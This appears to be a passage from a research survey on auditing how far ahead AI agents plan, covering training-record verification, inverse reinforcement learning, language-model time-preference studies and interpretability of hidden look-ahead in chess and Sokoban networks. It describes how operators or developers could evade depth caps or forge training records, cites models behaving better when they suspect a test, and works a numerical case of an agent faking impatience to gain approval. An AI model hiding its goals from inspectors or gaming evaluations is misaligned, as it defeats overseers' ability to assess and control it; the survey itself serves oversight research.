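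An inspector could use records of past decisions to check whether the cap was in force between visits. The operator would log the state, action, seed and cap for each decision, and immediately send the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, which would expose any later edits. The inspector could then pick logged decisions at random and rerun the declared planner on them to see whether it chooses the same actions.

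A single matching replay is weak evidence that the cap was in force, because a deeper search often chooses the same action as a shallow one. Suppose the operator always exceeds the cap, and this changes one action in ten. An inspector who replays 50 random decisions would then have a 99.5% chance of finding a mismatch. If the operator exceeds the cap in only 1% of decisions, the chance falls to about 5%, and the inspector would need about 3,000 replays to raise it to 95%. An operator who cheats this rarely will probably do so when the stakes are highest, so inspectors should replay more of the important decisions.

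## How to check how far ahead an agent's goals reach

Replaying a planner's decisions can show that it stops searching at step 5. But if an evaluator supplies its leaf values, the agent may still act for rewards hundreds of steps away. How far its goals reach then depends largely on the discount factor its developer used in training, which is not recorded in the finished network. An inspector can look for evidence in the training records, the agent's choices and its internal activity.

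### Records of the training run

Anyone with the same starting weights, data and settings, including the discount factor, can rerun a training process. If a developer trained at γ = 0.99 but recorded 0.5, rerunning the training with the recorded value would produce different weights.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains why repeating a whole training run is impractical. It would take as much computation as the original, and developers would probably refuse to hand over their data, weights and settings. Small hardware differences also make two runs with identical inputs produce different results.

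*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes *proof-of-learning*, which lets an inspector check a training run in pieces. The developer saves a series of checkpoints, each containing the weights at that point, a list of the data that produced them, and extra information such as the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights). The inspector picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the inspector rejects the proof.

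An inspector can sometimes detect a false discount factor from a single update. Suppose an agent learns by temporal-difference updates, receives no reward for a step and values the next state at 10. Its estimate for the current state then moves towards 5 if γ is 0.5 and towards 9.9 if γ is 0.99, a far larger difference than rounding errors would cause. Early in training, when most estimates are near zero, the two updates may be almost identical, so the inspector should also replay later parts of training.

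The computation an inspection takes depends on how much of the training run the inspector replays. Suppose a record has 1,000 pieces and the developer secretly used γ = 0.99 in ten of them. Replaying 50 pieces at random takes 5% of the original computation and has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 260 pieces. A developer might save computation by lengthening the agent's horizon only in a short final stage, so the inspector should always replay the end of the run and confirm that the final weights match the ones in use.

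A developer might also edit the record afterwards. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) prevents this with a signed cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record. But the scheme requires a replay to reproduce the weights exactly, which hardware differences rule out for large runs. If an inspector instead allows some mismatch, the developer could train at γ = 0.99 and then construct checkpoints that seem to lead to the same weights at γ = 0.5.

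*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a scheme that makes such forgeries harder. It defines a *proof-of-training-data* as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Under the scheme, the developer commits to the run's random seed in advance, and so cannot later choose randomness that suits a false record. A second check uses the tendency of models to temporarily overfit data they have just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data it has supposedly just seen, the record is suspect. These checks caught every attack known from the proof-of-learning literature, though someone may invent new ones. The second check concerns only the data, so a run on the same data with a different γ could pass it.

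Reinforcement learning makes checking harder because the agent produces its own data by acting. An inspector can rerun a chess game or a simulator, but if the agent learned from a live service, the inspector can't rerun its past interactions with customers and has to trust the developer's log of them.

Even a perfect record shows only which discount factor (γ) the developer used. Training at γ = 0 can still produce far-sighted behaviour if the developer selects between agents, as in population-based training, or if the reward itself reflects the future, as in MONA. An inspector therefore has to examine how agents are selected and the reward function as well as the discount factor.

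### What choices reveal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goals that would explain an agent's choices. An agent that waits for a reward may be patient or may want the reward very much, so it is hard to infer from its choices how far ahead its goals reach.

Suppose an agent turns down a reward of 1 now and waits one step for a prize. The inspector does not know R, the prize's value to the agent. The agent could have a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and R = 1.5, which makes the delayed prize worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, or γ = 0.5 and R = 2.5, which makes it worth 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. If the inspector lengthens the delay to three steps, the first agent still waits and the second takes the 1. But a third agent, with γ = 0.5 and R = 9, makes the same choice as the first at every delay.

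| Delay of the prize | γ = 0.9, R = 1.5 | γ = 0.5, R = 2.5 | γ = 0.5, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.35 (waits) | 1.25 (waits) | 4.50 (waits) |
| 2 steps | 1.22 (waits) | 0.63 (takes the 1) | 2.25 (waits) |
| 3 steps | 1.09 (waits) | 0.31 (takes the 1) | 1.13 (waits) |
| 4 steps | 0.98 (takes the 1) | 0.16 (takes the 1) | 0.56 (takes the 1) |

To separate the first agent from the third, the inspector must also vary the immediate reward. The first agent switches to the immediate reward once it exceeds 1.35 when the delayed reward is one step away, or 1.09 when it is three steps away. Dividing the second figure by the first cancels R and leaves the discount for the two extra steps, so γ² = 0.81 and γ = 0.9. The third agent's switching points are 4.50 and 1.13, a ratio of 0.25, so its γ is 0.5.

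This works only if the agent values an immediate reward of 2 twice as much as a reward of 1. If the value it places on a reward grows with the square root of the amount, a true γ of 0.9 will look like 0.81, and the effective horizon will seem to be about 5 steps instead of 10. Doubt about whether the reward will arrive has a similar effect. An agent with γ = 0.99 that sees a 10% risk per step of losing the reward makes the same choices as an agent with γ = 0.89 that sees no risk. Both errors make the agent look more short-sighted than it is.

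### How far inverse reinforcement learning can go

Outside a controlled test, the inspector may not be able to set the rewards and can only watch what the agent does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how little this reveals. They assume an agent that earns a small bonus for acting randomly, so that it sometimes takes every action but takes better ones more often. Suppose the inspector knows exactly how often the agent takes each action a in each state s, and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Any reward function of the form

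$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

then explains the behaviour perfectly. Here π is the observed policy, λ sets the size of the bonus for randomness, and T gives the chance of moving to state s′. The function v, which turns out to be the agent's value function, can be anything at all. So can γ, as long as it is at least 0 and below 1.

At γ = 0 the last term disappears. If v is also zero, the formula describes a completely myopic agent that gets more reward from the actions it takes more often. Watching an agent in one unchanging environment therefore cannot rule out any discount factor, however long the inspector watches. The reward function has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers, but the policy provides only 300 independent ones because the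 probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

Cao and colleagues also prove that more varied observations help recover the reward. If two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. However, the theorem assumes the discount factors are known, and the inspector is trying to find the discount factor.

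*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers both the reward function and the discount factors of several expert agents, which share the reward function but each have their own discount factor. The method tries every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In the environments designed for the test, only the true combination could reproduce the experts' behaviour. But in a toy environment with only two experts, some reward function reproduced their behaviour for every pair of discount factors. About 40% of these reward functions predicted behaviour poorly in new tasks, so a wrong guess can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still fail when the task changes.

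An inspector could ask a developer to train several agents with the same reward function but different discount factors. This would supply the variety the method needs, but the inspector would again need training records to confirm that the reward function was the same. Changing the environment is more practical, since an inspector with a copy of the agent can do it without the developer's help.

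Too few observations can make an agent's goals appear to reach less far ahead than they do. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) proposes choosing the reward and discount factor (γ) that best predict demonstrations held back from the fitting. It assumes that the agent always takes a single best action in each state and that the effects of actions are known. When the demonstrations cover few states, a γ below the agent's own often predicts better, because a higher γ allows more possible policies and so more ways to overfit. *Overfitting* happens when a flexible model fits accidents in a small sample as if they were real patterns. Under the paper's restrictions on the reward, γ = 0 allows only one policy.

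A low estimate of how far ahead an agent's goals reach is a useful simplification when the aim is to imitate an expert, but it is a dangerous error in an inspection. A patient agent will look short-sighted to an inspector who has seen little of its behavior.

Kim and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their model of pedestrians and drivers, so they assumed that planners of every depth share one reward function. This let them compare the depths they inferred with participants' questionnaire answers, and they found correlations with anxiety and impulsivity. Researchers have given language models similar questionnaires.

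### Time preferences in language models

Most of these experiments offer a choice between money now and more money later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models either $1,000 now or an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount the model found as attractive as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, the model gives money at that delay a weight of one half. Plotting the weights against the delays produces a discount curve.

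GPT-4o's discount curve was close to hyperbolic and far from exponential, and hyperbolic curves fitted better as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The curve's shape alone does not establish this, because hyperbolic discounting can be gentle or steep. If a reward t months away has a weight of 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting, money five years away keeps 63% of its value at k = 0.01 and less than 2% at k = 1. The main analysis also leaves out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

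*EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 models, asking each to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It asked every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. The choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correspond to effective horizons of roughly 27 and 9 years. All but one model answered fairly consistently, and giving the user any of 36 names barely changed the results.

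These rates may describe financial advice more than the models' own goals. A competent adviser would recommend a rate close to what a bank pays, whatever the adviser's own preferences. *EconEvals* also tested adding one sentence to the prompt that stated which interest rate the user preferred, and the 15 models tested followed it in 94% to 100% of choices. In this test, a language model's discount rate is closer to a default that the prompt can change than to something training has fixed.

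Other experiments give conflicting results. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted future money more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. By its figures, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not reliably become more willing to wait as the later reward grew or the delay shrank. Differences in the models and questions may explain much of the disagreement, but an inspector cannot assume that a rate measured with one questionnaire holds elsewhere.

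Reasoning before answering can also change how patient a model appears. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models write out their reasoning first, a 4-billion-parameter model became more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

### From stated preferences to actions

A preference for later money is weak evidence of foresight if the model has not understood the timing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and gave them a deadline for the outcome. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the reward. Of 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini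 2.5 Pro and the Claude family chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

Even a consistent preference may have no effect on a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked the preferences of seven models over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

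Entries that models wrote for an outcome they ranked highly beat entries for one they ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman did not study time preference, but their result is a reason for caution when using effort to measure it. A model that worked equally hard for an outcome next week and one in ten years might be very patient, or the outcome might not affect its effort at all.

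A model's preferences can be inferred from how it plays games, without relying on the model's own description of them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three models with 27 to 31 billion parameters play games about shared resources. In one game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. Their statistical model estimates the weight a player gives to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, equality and the environment. At the same time, it estimates a discount factor and the probability that the player looks only one step ahead.

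A small contribution could come from selfishness, discounting or a failure to look ahead, and Abels and colleagues note that these explanations can trade off against one another. To separate the explanations, they varied the length of the games, the stakes and the partner's strategy across 500 scenarios per game, and told the model what rule its partner would follow. The preferences models expressed in standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how they played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

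An inspector should therefore prefer several varied games to a questionnaire. But these games lasted at most five rounds, so they cannot distinguish an agent that looks ten steps ahead from one that looks a thousand.

### Looking inside the network

If an agent's behaviour is ambiguous, its network's internal activity might show how far ahead it looks. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity, on Qwen3-4B. At one layer, a probe distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy. Copying activity from one run of the model into another changed the model's choices, so the time information in that activity helps determine the answer.

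However, the same layers also carried unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. The probe also detected the time horizon of the answers and deadlines the model was given, and a model can represent "ten years" accurately without having goals that reach that far.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, also changed the preference. They recorded the activity of Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, on short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions. They took the difference between the average activity for each kind of answer, then added or subtracted it while the model chose between money now and money later.

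Without a push towards the short or long term, the model required a later payment about 2.7 times as large as an immediate one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. A strong push towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.3, and an equally strong push towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. At ten years, the required payment was more than 56 times as large under the short-term push as under the long-term one. Pushes in random directions had smaller and inconsistent effects.

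Mráz and Shenk warn that the direction may represent more than time, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. The strongest pushes were also large compared with the network's normal activity. On a travel-planning test, a moderate push towards the long term helped the model satisfy more common-sense requirements, while a push towards the short term made it do worse. A very large push either way harmed its performance.

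These results weaken the case for relying on training to lock in a short horizon. A deployer with open weights could add such a direction at run time, without further training. Like fine-tuning, this would probably work only if the network had already learned about long horizons.

Neither experiment lets the inspector measure γ. Researchers would first have to train many networks at known discount factors, find an internal difference that varies with γ, and show that it also does so in networks from other developers.

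### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers have tested more general audits by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and did not find it.

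The successful teams could search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws. A similar search might not reveal a long horizon, because the same records of states, actions and rewards can train an agent at γ = 0.5 or at 0.99.

AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 language models with planted behaviours, shows that an audit's success depends on how the behaviour was planted. An automated auditor had more success with models trained on documents describing the behaviour than with models trained on examples of it. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help the auditor reach the right conclusion. An agent can acquire a long planning horizon through reinforcement learning without being trained on a description of it, so such an agent may resemble the models that were harder to audit.

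### Agents that recognise a test

Language models can often tell when someone is testing them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. A question about $1,000 now or $2,000 in a year is also unusually easy to recognize as a test.

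Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training models not to secretly break rules had reduced the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they did. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

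A patient agent has more reason than a short-sighted one to hide how far ahead its goals reach. Suppose an inspector offers an agent a reward of 1 now or 10 after eight steps, and will approve it for use only if it takes the 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the later reward at 9.2, so it gives up 8.2 by pretending to be impatient. If approval brings a reward of 1 per step, starting 20 steps later, the agent values approval at about 82 and takes the 1. An agent with γ = 0.5 also takes the 1, but only because it values the later reward at 0.04.

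If the inspector knows how much the agent values each reward, waiting for the later one is good evidence that the agent is far-sighted, because a short-sighted agent gains nothing by faking patience. Taking the early reward does not show that the agent is short-sighted if it might have recognised the test, because a far-sighted agent could take that reward to hide its patience.

Inspectors can make a test harder for the agent to recognise by hiding the choice inside ordinary work. They can also study logged decisions from real use, where there is no test to recognise. But those logs rarely contain two options that differ only in delay, so the inspector also has to estimate the agent's rewards, and again has trouble telling whether the agent chose a later reward because it is patient or because it wanted that reward more.

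## Search hidden inside learned world models and evaluators

A learned component can extend a planner's foresight past its cap in two ways. An evaluator can hold *stored foresight*, meaning that training has built the results of earlier searches into its scores, which it returns without searching again. A network can also perform *live search*, working out possible futures each time it runs.

Stored foresight stops growing when training ends, and it is least reliable in situations unlike those in training. Live search can cope with new situations and may improve with more time. Both are hidden only because the cap on the explicit planner does not count them. None of the studies below shows a network trying to conceal its plans, and in several, researchers could read the plans with fairly simple tools.

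### Foresight stored in an evaluator

*Value iteration* is a standard way to compute how good each state is. It starts from any set of values v and updates all of them in rounds. In each round, the new value of a state s is the best the agent can do by looking one step ahead:

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and T stands for one round of updates. After k rounds, a state's value is the score of the best k-step plan from there, with the starting values v applied where the plan ends. A planner that searches one step on these values therefore chooses the same action as one that searches k+1 steps on the starting values:

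$$\arg\max_{a_0} \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma\,(T^{k}v)(s_1)\,\right] \;=\; \arg\max_{a_0}\, \max_{a_1,\dots,a_k} \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i=0}^{k} \gamma^{i} r_i + \gamma^{k+1} v(s_{k+1})\right]$$

The later actions may depend on the states the agent reaches. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) bases its analysis of multi-step planners on this identity.

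In the project that yields R at step 8, the agent passes through eight states after starting, and the last one pays R. All values begin at zero. The first round of updates gives the last state a value of R, the second gives the state before it a value of γR, and after eight rounds the first state after the start is worth γ⁷R. A planner that looks one step ahead then values starting the project at γ⁸R. At γ = 0.9, it starts the project if R is above 2.3, as an agent with no cap would.

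Rounds of training and steps of search add up, so a five-step search on values from 95 rounds makes the same choices as a 100-step search on the starting values. An inspector who logs the search will see only five steps. The discount factor still applies, so at γ = 0.5 the project is worth 0.004R whether training runs for eight rounds or eight thousand. A low discount factor in training therefore limits the foresight stored in the values, but a cap on search depth does not.

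The identity is exact only if the updates cover every state and use an accurate world model. A neural network can only approximate the result. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* says that search makes AlphaZero stronger by correcting its network's errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that deep look-ahead makes up for poor value estimates because each extra step shrinks their errors. But each step is only guaranteed to reduce an error to γ times its previous size, so at γ = 0.99 a five-step search may remove as little as 5% of it.

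Setting the leaf values to zero, as Holtman's design does, discards the foresight stored in them but not the foresight in a network that proposes moves. With zero leaf values, a shallow chess search gives nearly all moves the same score, so an AlphaZero-style planner would mostly play whatever the network proposed.

Leela learns to propose moves from the results of search. During its training games, a tree search examines each position and visits promising moves more often than others. The move-proposing part of the network then learns to match the share of visits each move received (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The network thus learns to predict in a single pass the result of searching many positions. A new search guided by the improved network provides better targets for the next round of training.

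### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network could match a search's choices by recognising patterns. In chess, for example, a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, is usually a good move, and a network can learn to spot one without working out what happens next.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a Leela network considers future moves even with its tree search switched off. They had the network choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. Its training data came from an earlier Leela's searches. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for signs of a future move in the activations for the squares it would involve.

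They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker network did not, because those were more likely to require look-ahead. Below, the first and third moves are the player's, and the second is the opponent's reply.

The main test was *activation patching*. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran the network on the altered board and copied its activity at one square and layer into a run on the original board. If the network then became less confident in the winning move, the activity that had been replaced was important for choosing that move.

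Patching the square where the third move would land in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the winning first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent cut was from 50% to 37%.

*Attention heads* are parts of the network that pass information between squares. Jenner and colleagues also found that one head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting that connection to zero changed only one number out of about 1.5 million, but in more than a tenth of the puzzles the effect was at least as large as cutting the probability given to the correct move from 50% to 18%. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and seem to help the network calculate what a piece could do after the third move.

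A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead (the third move) from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

This is strong evidence of live look-ahead in these puzzles, but the researchers chose puzzles where they expected to find it. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also followed a single line of play in each position, so they do not show whether the network compares alternatives.

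*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and to alternative ones. Probes detected information about moves up to the seventh, counting the immediate move as the first. Their accuracy fell with distance and was low at the seventh move, but still higher than for an untrained network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the network's limit.

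How far ahead the network looked depended heavily on the type of position. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some five-move puzzles and almost none in others. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere. Probes found information about the opponent's moves, but patching could not show that the network used it directly.

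Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Corrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. This suggests that the network represented both lines, but does not show how it chooses between them.

These results show that a cap on the explicit planner may not limit the whole system's foresight. Suppose an engine searches four plies (single moves by one player) and then consults this network. The network's immediate move is the fifth ply, so its third move is the seventh ply and its seventh move is the eleventh. In some positions, the engine can draw on information about the eleventh ply, although the inspector's log ends at the fourth. The same layers produce both the move proposals and the leaf values, but Jenner et al. and Cruz measured the effect only on the proposals.

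None of the studies in this section examined a separate learned world model, but there is reason to expect hidden search there too. The Leela network learned to look ahead while learning to predict what a search would choose. A world model has a similar task when it has to predict something that plans, such as a chess opponent, a rival company or a person. Working out where a strong opponent's possible moves lead helps predict which one it will choose. A planner capped at one step might then receive predictions that depend on what the opponent can achieve ten steps later.

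### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A network can also look further ahead than its moves suggest. In a study posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, Sandmann and colleagues examined the same Leela network layer by layer. They adapted the *logit lens*, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The network's playing rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the next-to-last and 2,268 after the last.

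In some puzzles, however, a middle layer chose the winning move and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played.

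The winning line in these puzzles usually involved a sacrifice (87% of cases), but the network usually ranked a quiet move higher (68%). Many of the missed solutions were simple. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves from the player.

Look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions when Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still the network's top choice just before the final stage of the last layer, so most of the overriding happened in that stage.

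The later layers also shifted towards safe play, giving more weight to protecting the player's king and limiting the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift caused the forgetting, the researchers pushed the network's activity the other way. Reducing the weight given to limiting the opponent's threats in the next-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steering also solved 34% of those where no layer had found the answer. This suggests that some of the gain comes from making the network play more boldly, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices, and not only from recovering answers it had already found. A middle layer might also have found some sacrifices by luck or by recognizing a pattern, without looking ahead. When the researchers cut the single connection in layer 12, the winning move lost its top place in 30% of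 the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the move was leading near the end. The share that depends on look-ahead may be higher, since other connections can carry the same information.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the winning move, so training did not teach the network to miss these particular moves. Safe play works well in most games, and the network seems to have applied it to rare positions where it is wrong.

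An inspector who judges a network by its choices may underestimate how far ahead it computes. Someone who tested this network on the forgotten puzzles would conclude that it cannot find a two-move checkmate, yet a deployer could recover much of that ability by steering the network or adding a small search. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's evaluator scored the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose, so a one-ply search comparing the two scores would prefer the winning move.

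### Plans in a network with no planner

In Sokoban, a grid puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. DeepMind researchers found in 2019 that a network called DRC plays Sokoban well without an explicit world model or search program. A depth cap could not limit such an agent because it has no explicit search to cap.

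The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activity over from one step of the game to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more puzzles when it gets a few extra steps to compute before moving. This suggests that it computes its moves during play, since stored answers would not improve while the agent stood still.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an agent's plans in its network's activity. They trained simple probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

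Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop. The network extended some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, working on several at once. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which explores from both ends of a problem until the paths meet. In some puzzles, the network started on an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It also formed plans on boards unlike those in training, including ones with extra boxes or walls that appeared and disappeared during play.

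To check that the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They then altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Alterations based on untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

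Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that it plans far ahead. On hard puzzles, excluding the first five steps, their probe predicted box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy.

The network was trained with γ = 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of 33 steps. At that γ, a reward 50 steps away still keeps 22% of its weight, and the agent earned 10 points for finishing a puzzle but only 1 for placing a box. Training therefore gave it a strong incentive to plan past its effective horizon. We can't infer from this result how far ahead the same network would plan if it were trained at γ = 0.5.

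### Whether the network compares its plans

The two teams disagreed about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues concluded that it forms plans, evaluates them and revises them. Taufeeque and colleagues agreed that it has plans and improves them, but found no sign that it draws up several plans, scores each and picks the best. They had low confidence in this conclusion.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bush and colleagues counted the network's abandoning a blocked route as evaluation, citing examples as evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues reserved "search" for an explicit choice among competing plans by their predicted value. They trained a probe to find such values, but it did not find them. They also found that the puzzles on which the network benefited most from extra time were not those on which A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions.

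A later paper by an overlapping team helps to explain both results. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network's weights build a plan. Certain parts of its activity, which they call path channels, each stand for movement in one direction. Strong activity at a square means that the agent or a box will move that way from there. Planning then works roughly as follows:

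1. The network activates short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. Where two paths lead from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

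The network compares paths square by square, without needing to compute a total score for each complete plan. That may be why the earlier probe for such scores found nothing. To confirm that paths compete, the researchers cut the connections through which two equally good paths suppressed each other, and both paths stayed active.

The strength of a path does not correspond to discounted reward either. Each step costs the agent 0.1 points, but longer paths are not weaker. Short paths tend to win the competition because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this effect to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An inspector therefore could not read γ from the strength of these paths, even though γ shaped the training that produced them.

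The agent's plan depends heavily on activity kept from one step to the next. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other channels. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same kinds of mechanism.

### Walking in circles to think

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a loop before it touches a box, ending where it started. The loop lowers its score, but the network computes at every step, so the extra steps give it more time to work on its plan.

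Taufeeque and colleagues, who call this behaviour *pacing*, tested this explanation. Most loops began in the first five steps of a puzzle, when a wrong push could still make it unsolvable. During loops, the plan's accuracy improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before starting, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared.

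They also replaced individual loops with waiting periods of the same length. In at least 60% of puzzles, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. Finally, they trained new versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the agents stood still more, while the total time they spent standing still or walking in loops stayed about the same. Some loops may still be accidents, but it is hard to explain all these results unless most loops serve to gain time.

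The extra computation makes the agent less short-sighted. When it lacked the six extra computation steps it needed to solve a puzzle, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

An agent can get around a limit on computation per action by pacing in circles while it plans, because it uses the same amount of computation at every step, whether it is pacing or carrying out a finished plan. The loops would count toward a limit on the number of actions, such as Osogami's. Clearing the network's memory after each step would stop the agent from carrying an unfinished plan forward, but would greatly reduce its performance. A theoretical bound on such search would have to include computation carried over from earlier steps.

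### Planning inside language models

A language model trained only to predict the next token may still learn to plan, because the people who wrote its training text were planning. The best prediction of the next word can depend on how the sentence will end.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a strict test for latent planning. A model must represent a later word, and that representation must both cause the model to write the word and shape the words leading up to it. In one task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer, "accountant", needs "an" before it, so the model has to represent the noun when it chooses the article.

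Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. The two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing internal features that represented the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in the middle-sized models that often got the article wrong.

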